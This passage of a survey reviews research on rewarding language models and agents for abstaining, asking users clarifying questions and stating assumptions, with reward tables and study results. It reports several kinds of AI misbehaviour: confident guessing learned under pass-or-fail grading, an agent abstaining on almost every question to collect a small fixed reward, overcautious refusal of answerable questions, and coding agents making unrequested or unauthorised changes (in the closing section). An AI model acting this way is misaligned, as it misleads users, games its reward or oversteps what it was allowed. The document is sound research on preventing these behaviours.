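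After training only on mathematics, the models also began to decline factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all the aliens live. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99 per cent of these. But the factual test contained no answerable questions, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored just as well.

Later experiments found the same effect with other models and algorithms. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on examples of good refusals, then trained it with GRPO. After fine-tuning alone, the model declined 51.9 per cent of unanswerable questions. A version trained without unanswerable questions declined 4.4 per cent. It also had the best accuracy on answerable questions, 67.5 per cent against 55.4, and wrongly declined almost none of them, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would prefer it.

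*EchoSpec* (2026) extends the finding to search agents, using questions whose supporting evidence had been deleted from the searchable documents. In three separate runs, training an agent to match reference answers cut its abstention rate on these questions from 47 per cent to between 3 and 14 per cent within 100 steps.

### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such guessing to the way people grade models. When a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know", the answering threshold from the previous section falls to zero, so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines mark answers strictly right or wrong, including SWE-bench, which uses GitHub issues and gives no credit for admitting uncertainty.

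The argument concerns the best strategy for a given grading scheme, not how fast, or whether, a particular training algorithm will find it. For GRPO, the advantages show how training discourages abstention. If a group of eight attempts at one question contains three correct answers, four wrong ones and one "I don't know", the average reward is 0.375, so the abstention gets an advantage of −0.375, the same as a wrong answer. If no attempt is correct, every advantage is zero. Pass-or-fail training on answerable questions therefore discourages abstention on questions the model sometimes solves and never encourages it on the others. The model uses the same weights for unanswerable questions, which would explain why it stops declining to answer those too.

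Kalai and colleagues propose that each benchmark question should state a confidence target t and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The penalty is 1 at a target of 0.5 and 9 at a target of 0.9. This makes t the confidence above which answering has a better expected score than abstaining.

### Charging for wrong answers

The simplest change to the training reward is to penalise wrong answers more than abstentions. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed penalty of 1. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) trains a separate model for each of several penalties, a method called Reinforced Hesitation. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to follow a target p that the user writes in the prompt.

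| Reward scheme | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wei and colleagues | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Mohamadi and colleagues | 1 | −λ, fixed for each model | 0 |
| He and colleagues, before rescaling | 1 | −p/(1 − p) | 0 |

None of these schemes requires knowing whether a question is answerable. The same reward encourages abstaining on hard questions and discourages it on easy ones. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, a group of one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions has an average reward of −0.5, so each abstention gets an advantage of +0.5. With five correct answers, two wrong ones and one abstention, the average is 0.375 and the abstention gets an advantage of −0.375.

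Wei and colleagues trained models on one set of factual questions and tested them on that set and three others. With retrieved documents in the prompt, a Llama model trained on a right-or-wrong reward averaged 52.2 per cent right and 47.7 per cent wrong, with almost no abstentions. Training on the three-valued reward lowered the share of right answers by about 8 points, to 44.4 per cent, and the share of wrong answers by about 29 points, to 18.8 per cent. The model trained this way abstained 84.5 per cent of the time on a subset of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly.

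The researchers also tried rewards of +0.5 and −0.5 for abstaining. On their main test, the model trained with +0.5 abstained on 33.7 per cent of questions, compared with 24.0 per cent at a reward of zero and 15.4 per cent at −0.5. They recommend zero because it gave the highest share of right answers minus wrong ones, but that score uses the same weights as the recommended reward. If a user values an abstention at half a correct answer, the +0.5 model scores higher than the zero-reward model, by about 52 points to 49.

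In Reinforced Hesitation, Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty while training models on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie, others always tell the truth, and the solver must work out who is who. With no penalty, the model got about 15 per cent of puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of λ = 1, it got under 2 per cent wrong, and abstained on about 10 per cent of the easier puzzles and 60 per cent of the harder ones. With λ = 20, it abstained on everything. The model trained at λ = 10 nearly did the same, abstaining on 97 per cent of easy puzzles around step 80, but that rate fell back to 10 per cent by step 300.

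On harder school mathematics, the λ = 1 model gave about 1 percentage point fewer correct answers and 5 points fewer wrong ones. At λ = 10, wrong answers fell from 11.4 to 2.75 per cent, but the model abstained on 34 per cent of problems and correct answers fell by about 26 points. Compared with the model that always answers, the λ = 10 model is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about three times as much harm as a correct one does good.

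Running a separate model for each level of risk is awkward, but stating the risk in a prompt has little effect without training. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that wrong answers would lose them up to 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained a single model with the penalty stated in its prompt, its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across penalties, compared with 34 for the separate models.

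Che and colleagues found that GRPO's division by the standard deviation can override the designed penalty. The division also hides the target from such a model, as He and colleagues point out. In a group of four wrong answers and four abstentions, each wrong answer gets an advantage of −1 and each abstention +1, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. In an earlier method that used this division, most groups contained only one or two reward values, and the model behaved the same at every target.

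Dropping the division restores the difference, but the penalty then grows without limit as p approaches 1, so a few high-target questions can dominate the update. He and colleagues therefore multiply all the rewards for a question by (1 − p)^b, and raise b from 0 to 1 over the course of training. When b reaches 1, a correct answer at p = 0.9 earns 0.1 and a wrong one −0.9. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the break-even confidence at p.

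As the accuracy target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the 4-billion-parameter model declined to answer rose from about 19 to 49 per cent, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 per cent, still below the highest target. The model usually met its target on competition mathematics, but it fell short by an average of 38 points on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions. When required to answer every question, it was right 57.4 per cent of the time, compared with 58.2 per cent for a model with pass-or-fail training, so learning to follow the target reduced its ability only slightly.

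### Paying a search agent to stop

In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to search Wikipedia and answer questions that require several facts. Their reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a variable amount for saying the evidence is insufficient.

A fixed reward for abstaining worked badly for an agent with no prior search training. With the reward set at only 0.05, the agent abstained on 99.9 per cent of questions and got none right. A correct answer would have earned 20 times as much, but an untrained agent rarely finds one, and abstaining takes no searching. GRPO probably made this worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. In a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, a reward gap of 0.05 therefore produces the same advantages as a gap of 1.

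Zhang and colleagues instead set the amount separately for each question. They first measure how often an agent without abstention training answers it correctly, and call this rate s. The base reward for abstaining is

r = 1 − max(s, 0.05)^γ

where γ, between 0 and 1, is what they call the courage factor. At γ = 1, abstaining earns more than the expected reward for answering whenever s is below 0.5. At γ = 0.2, the break-even point drops to about 0.25. A question with s = 0.3 then pays about 0.21 for abstaining, so the agent does better to try. A further adjustment lowers the payment when the agent abstains more often across a batch than these rates predict, and raises it when the agent abstains less.

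For an agent that had first learned to search from a stronger model's examples, the variable reward with γ = 0.2 cut wrong answers from about 44 to 28 per cent of all questions. Correct answers fell from 55.2 to 52.9 per cent. A fixed reward of 0.2 removed about as many wrong answers but left only 48.8 per cent correct. The variable reward requires an extra pass over the training set to estimate s, and it was tested on only one model.

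They also tried the remedy from the mathematics study, adding unanswerable questions to ordinary pass-or-fail training. The agent with no prior search training abstained on 6 per cent of test questions when a tenth of the training questions were unanswerable, and on 52 per cent when three tenths were. The agent that had learned from examples abstained on less than 2 per cent in every case. It almost never abstained before this training, and GRPO can only reinforce responses that appear among the sampled attempts. These rates cover all test questions, so they do not show how often either agent would decline a question that had no answer.

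### Paying for the missing fact

Because "I don't know" is the same response to every question, a model can learn to give it without finding out what is wrong with the question, and still be rewarded whenever the question is unanswerable. Liang and colleagues therefore split the reward in two. A model that abstains on an unanswerable question receives 0.3, plus another 0.7 if it correctly names what is missing.

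| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | not possible |
| Any other answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", missing fact not named correctly | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", missing fact named correctly | −1 | 1.0 |

One of their examples gives an equation for x and asks for x² + y without defining y. To earn the full reward, the model has to point out that y is undefined. That explanation would earn nothing extra on the blackboard problem, where the starting number is missing. No stock phrase fits many questions, so the model has to work out what each one lacks. The missing fact resembles the certificates in the previous section, except that a small judge model checks the explanation against a reference written in advance. The researchers chose a strict judge to make it harder for a vague remark about insufficient information to pass.

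In one run without the initial fine-tuning on examples, the model learned to decline 65.1 per cent of unanswerable questions but correctly named the missing fact in only 8.5 per cent, so it earned little beyond the 0.3 for declining. With the fine-tuning, it declined 68.1 per cent and named the missing fact in 55.1 per cent. Most of that skill came from the examples, because a version trained without the extra 0.7 for naming the fact still reached 50.2 per cent. The reward for explanations improves an ability the model already has, but it is a poor way to teach that ability from scratch because correct explanations are too rare at first to reinforce.

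When Liang and colleagues removed the penalty of 1 for declining an answerable question, the model declined 82.4 per cent of unanswerable questions, but it also declined 36.2 per cent of answerable ones, up from 20.4 per cent.

### Two kinds of refusal

A model that declines every question gets a perfect score on unanswerable ones, so a refusal rate on unanswerable questions means little without the refusal rate on answerable ones. The studies used different tests, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

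| Study and setting | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, 10% unanswerable training problems | 73–90% for three models, 1% for the fourth | accuracy reported instead: down by up to 10 points |
| Wei and colleagues, penalty 1 | 84.5% of questions that almost no method could answer | 2.7% of school mathematics problems |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, λ = 1 | none in the puzzle test | about 10% of easier puzzles, 60% of harder ones |
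| He and colleagues, target 0.9 | no separate figure | 49% of all test questions |
| Zhang and colleagues, γ = 0.2 | no separate figure | 19% of all test questions |
| Liang and colleagues, full method | 68.1% | 20.4% |

Only Liang and colleagues report both measures on one test. Their untrained model declined 9.4 per cent of unanswerable questions and 18.8 per cent of answerable ones, so it hardly distinguished between the two. Training raised the first figure by almost 59 percentage points and the second by less than 2. The untrained model achieved part of this gain when its prompt included five worked examples, one of them unanswerable. It then declined 59.2 per cent of unanswerable questions and 23.2 per cent of answerable ones. A model about ten times larger, given the same kind of prompt, declined 66.2 and 15.0 per cent respectively, which is arguably a better balance than the trained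 model's.

The second column also mixes good and bad decisions. Declining a solvable puzzle is sensible if the model would have got it wrong. It is a loss only when the model would have answered correctly, and that loss looks small for the penalty of 1 on mathematics (about 1 point) and the variable reward for search agents (about 2 points).

### From answering questions to looking things up and asking

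An agent with a search tool can keep searching before it answers or gives up. Kalai and colleagues note that their argument still applies, because right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess whenever the search fails. The results of *EchoSpec* and of Zhang and colleagues support this for search agents.

Such an agent's chance of being right, though, depends on how thoroughly it has searched. *EchoSpec* measured how repeated claims in the search results affect this. With one such claim, agents reached the primary evidence in 53 to 72 per cent of attempts. With eight, the repetitions filled the top results, the agents stopped early, and the figure fell to between 20 and 31 per cent. If the reward depends only on the final response, "I don't know" gets the same reward after a thorough search as after none, so the agent has no reason to prefer the first. Having the agent name the missing fact would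 not fully solve this, because it can often tell from the question alone what it would need to find.

None of these studies trained a coding agent, so their evidence applies less directly to such agents. A coding agent often lacks information that only the user has, such as whether the exported customer list should include archived customers. Liang and colleagues deliberately leave out questions whose meaning is unclear, and Kalai and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition of an error. A bare "I don't know" would also be of little use to the database owner. A question to the user would count at best as an abstention under the reward schemes above, because none of them includes anyone to reply.

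## Rewards for asking the user and stating assumptions

Asking a question differs from abstaining because the agent can use the reply to finish the task. Reinforcement learning can teach an agent to do this only if someone in the training environment replies. In the export example, nobody was there to answer attempt D.

### Few chances to practise asking

*The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen Team filter out unclear tasks with a task-quality judge. The judge is an agent that receives the task description, a working copy of the project, the test scripts and sometimes the accepted fix. It reads files and runs commands, then decides whether the instruction is clear enough to work from and whether the tests match it. It looks for faults such as instructions only a few words long, references to private Slack discussions, and tests that expect a typo from the original fix.

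The team compared the judge's decisions with human labels using the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's positive labels that are right) and recall (the share of actual positives it finds). Depending on the set-up, the judge scored 91 to 95 per cent on clarity and 75 to 81 per cent on whether the tests match the instruction. Matching is harder to assess because the judge has to work out from the code what the tests cover.

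An internal Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning on the filtered tasks did better on two of three coding benchmarks than it did when trained without the filter, and similarly on the third. The filter also saves computing time. Low-quality tasks were far more common among those the model never solved, so some tasks that look hard are faulty.

The team's comparison measures how many issues the model solves but not how often it asks the user questions, so it does not test the earlier inference that filtering removes practice in noticing ambiguity. Instead of discarding unclear tasks, a developer could send them to an environment with a simulated user. This is a second language model that knows the missing details and answers questions about them.

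### What a question is worth

Suppose an agent passes 60 per cent of the time when it guesses an unstated requirement and 90 per cent when it knows the requirement. If a pass earns 1 and asking a question subtracts c, the agent earns 0.9 − c on average by asking and 0.6 by guessing, so asking earns more if c is below 0.3. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, give the general rule that an agent should ask when the expected value of the information outweighs the interruption, the delay and the user's loss of trust.

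If half the attempts in a GRPO group ask the user a question and earn 0.8 on average after a 0.1 penalty for asking, while the other half earn 0.6, asking has an expected advantage of +0.1. If there is no user and asking ends the attempt, the attempts that ask earn 0, and asking has an expected advantage of −0.3. Training can therefore encourage or discourage the same question on the same task, depending on whether anyone answers.

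The value of a question also depends on the task and the user. An agent that would pass 90 per cent of the time without asking gains nothing by asking, while one whose guesses pass 5 per cent of the time gains up to 0.85. If the user gives a useful reply only with probability q, and the agent guesses otherwise, the expected reward for asking is 0.6 + 0.3q − c. Asking is then worthwhile only if c is below 0.3q, or 0.15 if half the questions get a useful reply.

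### Questions that a bug reporter can answer

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, to write all of a coding agent's questions for the user before the agent starts work. GPT-5 simulates the user and has the full text of the issue. The coding agent then works from an incomplete version of the issue and the replies, and its weights never change.

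The researchers measured in advance which kinds of information matter, then rewarded questions about those. The simplest reward would be whether the agent's code passes the tests, but scoring each candidate set of questions that way would take a full coding attempt of up to 30 steps, which they considered too much computation.

To do this, they had GPT-5 rewrite real issues with one to three kinds of information left out. On 700 rewritten issues, the coding agent's success rate was 23.7 per cent, compared with 43.8 per cent on the full versions. The researchers then fitted a model that predicts success from the kinds of information present, and used Shapley values to divide its predictions among those kinds. The Shapley value of one kind is the average change in the prediction when that kind is added, taken over every order in which the kinds could be added. Suppose there are only two kinds,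 an error message and steps to reproduce the bug. If the error message raises predicted success by 20 points when added first and by 10 when added second, its Shapley value is 15 points.

Information about the error had the highest average value, 0.183, followed by implementation details at 0.098 and a description of the expected behaviour at 0.057. The confidence intervals overlap, so the researchers treat this order as indicative. They converted the values into weights, including 0.340 for a question about the error and 0.105 for one about expected behaviour.

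An important question is still useless if the user can't answer it. Someone reporting a bug can share an error trace but is unlikely to know the order in which the program's internal components run. The training reward counts a question as answerable if the full issue contains the answer. It averages four scores:

r = ¼ (r_non-redundancy + r_diversity + r_answerability + r_relevance)

Non-redundancy is the share of questions whose answers are not already in the incomplete issue. Diversity is the share that are neither near-copies of one another nor stock questions that would fit any issue. Answerability is the share that the user could answer, and relevance is the average Shapley-based weight. A judge model scores them in this order, and a set of questions that fails any threshold gets no reward. Checking non-redundancy first prevents an agent from getting reward by asking about things the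 issue already mentions, since those questions are always answerable.

The researchers tested the questions on 250 incomplete issues.

| Source of questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI, fine-tuned on examples only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| CLARITI, no answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI, no relevance reward | 32.0% | 2.2 |
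| CLARITI, full reward | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None needed: agent sees the full issue | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI matched GPT-5 with 41 per cent fewer questions. It solved only three more issues, so its real gain is in efficiency, with about 4.8 percentage points of success per question compared with 2.6 for GPT-5.

Without the answerability reward, reinforcement learning added almost nothing to fine-tuning. The researchers attribute this to unanswerable questions filling the agent's context with useless material. However, the reward scores do not reliably predict success. The fine-tuned version had a slightly higher share of answerable questions than the final one (38.2 against 37.3 per cent), but its solve rate was 12.6 percentage points lower. The fine-tuned version asked half as many questions, and the share does not measure how much the agent learns in total. Even the final version got only about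 one usable answer per issue.

### Separate credit for when and how to ask

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) introduces CIGAsk, a method that trains a single model to decide whether to ask the user or continue the work, write the question and give the final answer. CLARITI never has to make that decision. CIGAsk's main test uses questions about financial tables, and 16 per cent of the questions are ambiguous. GPT-4o plays the user and is given the intended meaning of each question. It is instructed to answer only the point raised, never give figures, and push back on vague clarifying questions.

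In one case, the user asked for an operating loss carryforward (past losses that can reduce future tax) without naming a year, and the table covered 2018 and 2019. A prompted model asked for "more context", but the user only reworded the request, and the model answered 131,028. The trained model asked which period the user meant, learned it was the end of 2019, and correctly answered 73,260.

The outcome part of the reward measures how many words the final answer shares with the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another part depends on whether the model asked when it should have:

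| Request | Model asks | Model does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The remaining part, called counterfactual information gain, scores the question itself by how much the reply helps:

IG = log P(correct answer, given the conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer, given the conversation without it)

A frozen copy of the starting model supplies both probabilities. If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is log 3, or about 1.10, which Li and colleagues multiply by 0.3 to get a reward of about 0.33. A vague question that only leads the user to repeat the request earns almost no reward. They normalise this reward separately from the other two so that it is credited to the question rather than spread over the whole attempt.

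They also trained 7-billion-parameter versions without some of these parts.

| Training | Answer score | Asks on ambiguous requests | Asks on clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Outcome reward | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Outcome and information gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Outcome and when-to-ask bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

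The second row shows that adding a user to the environment is not enough. Under the outcome reward alone, the model rarely asked even though someone would have answered. This is probably because the fine-tuned model almost never asked to begin with, so there were few questions to reinforce. The when-to-ask bonus fixed most of this by penalising attempts that didn't ask for clarification, but it requires every training example to be labelled for whether the request is ambiguous.

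Asking on 26 per cent of clear requests also produces many unnecessary questions if most requests are clear. If 16 in every 100 requests are ambiguous, the full model asks on about 14 of those and on about 22 of the 84 clear ones, so around six in ten of the conversations in which it asks didn't need a question. With the same method, a different model, Gemma 2 9B, asked on 81.3 per cent of ambiguous requests and only 3.1 per cent of clear ones. Each result comes from a single run, so it's hard to tell how much of this difference is due to the starting model.

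### Bookings and photographs

*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) rewarded an agent for its questions and left task success out of the reward. The 7-billion-parameter agent books hotels, restaurants and trains for a user simulated by Claude Sonnet 4, and it cannot see the user's goal. It earns up to 1 for using the right format, which is a passage of reasoning followed by a question. A judge model adds a score for whether the question is relevant, clear, specific and useful.

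Before training, the agent completed 25.6 per cent of bookings. Fine-tuning on example conversations raised this to 28.8 per cent, and SpeakRL raised it to 46.2 per cent. The average conversation fell from 8.1 turns to 5.8. However, a simpler method that learns from pairs of conversations, one with the clarifying question and one without, reached 45.7 per cent. The 0.5-point difference between this method and SpeakRL is well within the margin of error, so the study is good evidence for training on clarification but not for this reward.

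The reward also has no penalty for needless questions, and the full format score requires a question, so the reward would favour asking even when the request is clear. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that this could lead to long or repetitive questions in other settings. They tested on conversations from the same set they used to build the training data. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that data, played the user and judged the questions, so the agent may partly have learned what suits one model.

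Cao, Wen and Wang (2026), in *Clarify or Answer*, dealt with questions about images. One of their examples shows a car in the left lane and asks whether driving there is allowed, which depends on the country. They divided the work among three models: a controller that decides whether to ask, a model that writes the question, and a model that answers. The controller learned from labelled examples. The question writer was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward that has five parts:

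| What the reward measures | Amount |
|---|---|
| The output ends with a question mark and has fewer than 50 words | +0.5, otherwise −0.5 |
| It targets the missing kind of information, according to word lists | +0.3, +0.1 or −0.1 |
| The user's reply changes the final answer | +0.5, otherwise −0.3 |
| It is not a rewording of the original question | +0.3, −0.1 or −0.3 |
| It resembles a reference question that people had approved, according to GPT-4o | 0 to 1 |

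The third part gives credit for any change in the answer, even from right to wrong, so Cao and colleagues use answer accuracy as their main measure. In testing, GPT-4o also plays the user, giving a plausible reply based on the image.

On a separate set of ambiguous and clear image questions, the 7-billion-parameter version answered 8.3 per cent correctly without training. It reached 16.5 per cent when the question writer had only been fine-tuned on examples, and 34.5 per cent with reinforcement learning. Asking every time gave 20.5 per cent, so choosing when to ask helped. But the controller chose correctly whether to ask on only 53 per cent of these questions, and a perfect controller would have raised accuracy to 41.8 per cent.

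### How late a question can still help

The exchanges in these four studies are short, or take place before the work starts. A coding agent may find out what it needs to know only after many steps. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much an answer helps at different points in a long task. In 84 tasks with a detail missing, they gave the agent that detail after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the actions a fully informed agent usually needs. The agent couldn't ask questions, so the results reflect the value of the answer and not the agent's skill in asking.

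The table gives the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds. The goal is what the agent should produce, an input is a data source or file, and a constraint is a rule or limit.

| Missing detail and type of task | Given at the start | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool use | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, tool use | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
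| Goal, coding | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, coding | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint, coding | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal helped a great deal 10 per cent of the way through and almost not at all by 50 per cent. In the coding tasks, even an answer at 90 per cent was better than none, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. The groups are small, with 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, and some late answers scored higher than a complete request, so only the large differences are reliable.

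Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with an upper limit:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C)

Here C is the share of the actions so far that depended on the missing detail. If half of them did, a question worth 0.3 at the start is now worth at most 0.15. The formula assumes that the agent can't undo those actions. Code is easier to revise than a message already sent, which may be why late answers still helped in the coding tasks.

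In simulated office work, three models from late 2025 could choose whether to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, and its first question came on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, with its first question on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. A fixed bonus for asking, like the one in CIGAsk, would not encourage earlier questions, because it is the same at any point in the task. An outcome reward, however, favours early questions because an agent that learns the goal early succeeds more often.

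### Counting missed questions and needless ones

Most benchmarks give an agent that correctly guesses a missing detail the same score as one that asks for it. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 coding and database tasks on which guessing rarely works. Annotators removed or obscured three to five details, called blockers, in each task. The benchmark includes a task only if models passed it at most 5 per cent of the time without help, and at least one model passed it close to 90 per cent of the time with every detail supplied. A language model plays the user. It returns the stored detail if a question targets a blocker, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

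Their measure, Ask-F1, combines two shares:

precision = relevant questions / all questions

recall = blockers resolved / all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a task has five blockers, an agent that resolves four of them with 50 questions has 80 per cent recall but 8 per cent precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5 per cent. An agent that asks two questions and resolves two blockers scores 57 per cent, and an agent that never asks gets no credit.

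The table shows the results of four models from early 2026 on the coding tasks. A pass means at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Passes with all details | Passes when it has to ask | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 56.5% | 23.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 52.3% | 27.0% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 47.5% | 36.2% | 41.1% |
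| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 26.3% | 34.6% | 29.9% |

All four models did better on the database tasks, where Claude Opus 4.6 passed 39.3 per cent. On coding, the same model has the lowest Ask-F1 and the highest pass rate. A pass requires resolving every blocker, and needless questions don't affect the pass rate. Ask-F1 weights precision and recall equally, however much a question bothers the user, so a developer whose users don't mind questions might prefer the model with the lower Ask-F1.

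Trinh and colleagues also used a version of Ask-F1 as a training reward. They report that reinforcement learning on it improved both the questions and the pass rate of a 32-billion-parameter model, and that the gains carried over between coding and database tasks. Of these experiments, this is the closest to ordinary agent work, because the model has to discover most of the gaps as it works. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61 per cent of blockers when it could explore the database, but only 11 per cent when it saw only the task description. A model like CLARITI, which asks all its questions before starting, would probably miss many of these gaps.

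Every HiL-Bench task needs at least three answers, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent avoids asking when no question is needed. Pu and colleagues include such cases among 285 variants, which they made by removing details from existing tasks. They ran agents on each variant several times without supplying the missing details. The agents always failed on 121 variants, had mixed results on 94, and reliably worked out the missing detail on 70, where a question would mostly waste the user's time.

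They also discarded variants that had turned into a different but complete task. For example, if a request to find users aged 18 to 34 loses the age range, it becomes a request to find all users, and nothing in it would prompt a question. The request to "export the customer list" also sounds complete until the agent finds the archived customers. Replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make a confident wrong assumption, whereas deleting the detail sometimes made the gap easier to notice.

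Pu and colleagues use a simulated user that answers questions about the removed details and responds to any other question by telling the agent to use its best judgement. They score each model by how much its performance improves per question. On tool-use tasks with two details missing, letting Claude Opus 4.5 ask questions raised its pass rate from 38.7 to 80.6 per cent. GPT-5.2 asked too often and the Gemini models too rarely.

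### Proceeding on a stated assumption

An agent can finish the work and state its assumption instead of asking, as attempt A did with the archived customers. The user can then correct a wrong assumption, though this requires some rework.

Suppose the agent guesses the requirement correctly two thirds of the time, a right guess leads to a pass 90 per cent of the time, and a wrong guess always fails. Silent guessing then passes 60 per cent of the time, as before. If the agent states its assumption and the user reads it and corrects it when it's wrong, the agent eventually passes 90 per cent of the time. One time in three, the correction reduces the return by k, so the average return is 0.9 − k/3. Asking first returns 0.9 − c, so stating the assumption is better when k is less than 3c.

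With a penalty of 0.1 for asking a question, asking earns an expected reward of 0.8. Stating an assumption earns about 0.83 if the penalty for rework is 0.2, but only 0.7 if it is 0.6. Changing the columns in an export is easy to redo, so the agent should usually go ahead and mention its choice. Deleting the archived customers would be harder to undo, so the agent should usually ask first. The calculation also assumes that the user reads the completion report and notices the mistake, which is less likely if the assumption is in a long list.

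None of the question rewards described above credits a stated assumption. Their outcome measures compare the result with one intended answer, so an agent that openly states a wrong guess earns no credit for doing so, as with attempts A and B. Li and colleagues count a response that restates the request instead of asking something as a failed question. On HiL-Bench, an agent that explains its assumptions will still fail almost every task, because passing requires details it could hardly guess.

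The data for such a reward already exists. When researchers remove a detail from a task, they know which choice the agent has to make, so a judge could check whether the completion report mentions that choice. The reward would need some penalty for irrelevant statements, like the precision term in Ask-F1, or the agent could earn it by listing every trivial decision. This design is based on the benchmarks, and none of these studies has tested it.

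### Simulated users and real ones

All of these results depend on language models playing the user. A simulated user always replies, usually knows the answer, and has no other work to do. If real users are less helpful, an agent trained this way will ask too many questions. In the earlier example, if the user always gives a useful reply, a question with a penalty of 0.2 is worth asking because the limit is 0.3. If only half of real users' replies are useful, the limit falls to 0.15 and the agent would do better to guess.

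Some simulated users are stricter than a person would be. The CIGAsk experiments instruct GPT-4o, which plays the user, not to volunteer anything, and the HiL-Bench user dismisses even sensible questions if they don't match a stored blocker. A real colleague might offer the missing detail without a precise question. Rewards for answerable questions address part of the problem, although Vijayvargiya and colleagues note that real users may know more or less than the full issue contains.

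Li and colleagues tested how much the quality of the user's replies matters by replacing GPT-4o, as the simulated user, with smaller models. With a 7-billion-parameter user, the results hardly changed. With a 3-billion-parameter user, the answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.677, and the trained model asked about 46.2 per cent of ambiguous requests instead of 87.3 per cent. In a check of eight conversations, the smaller user's reply matched the intended meaning once, while the larger user's reply matched it all eight times. A model trained with an unreliable user therefore asks less, which is reasonable, but the experiment did not test users who are busy, annoyed or absent.

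None of the four training studies tested its model with real people. Li and colleagues leave human replies to future work, and Cao and colleagues expect them to be "noisier" than simulated ones. Feedback from real users could help, particularly in judging how much questions burden people. Simulated users never tire of questions, so researchers have to decide how heavily to penalise interruptions. CIGAsk's main test has no penalty for extra questions once a request is ambiguous.

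## How often coding agents go beyond the request

In the export example, attempt B passed its tests but also reformatted two unrelated files, and it received the same outcome reward as the careful attempt A. To measure how common such unrequested changes are, researchers first need a rule that separates B's reformatting from the edits the export button required.

### Requested work, necessary changes and expansions

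In the export example, the button is requested work, the new page address is a necessary side change, and B's reformatting is an expansion. Upgrading a library would be a necessary side change if the old version can't write the file, and an expansion otherwise.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, give a formal version. An action op is overeager if

op ∉ A, and either W(op) ≠ ∅ or R(op) ∩ S ≠ ∅

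Here A is the set of actions that the request authorises, explicitly or implicitly. W(op) is everything the action changes, R(op) is everything it reads, and S is a list of sensitive places, such as stored keys and the command history. Reading an ordinary file therefore never counts as going beyond the request, and neither does an action that the agent considers but doesn't take.

Deciding what belongs to A is difficult because users rarely list what is off limits. The vaguer the request, the more the agent has to infer. "Delete scratch.tmp" authorises one deletion, while "tidy up this folder" leaves the choice of files to the agent. It also matters whether the user can undo the action. Deleting the only copy of a password is permanent, unlike reformatting a file under version control. Actions that affect shared systems or other people's accounts need clearer permission than those confined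 to the user's own folder. In the benchmark's catalogue of 55 kinds of action, for instance, an agent may send code to a side branch of a project without explicit permission, but not to the main branch.

### When the prompt states the limits

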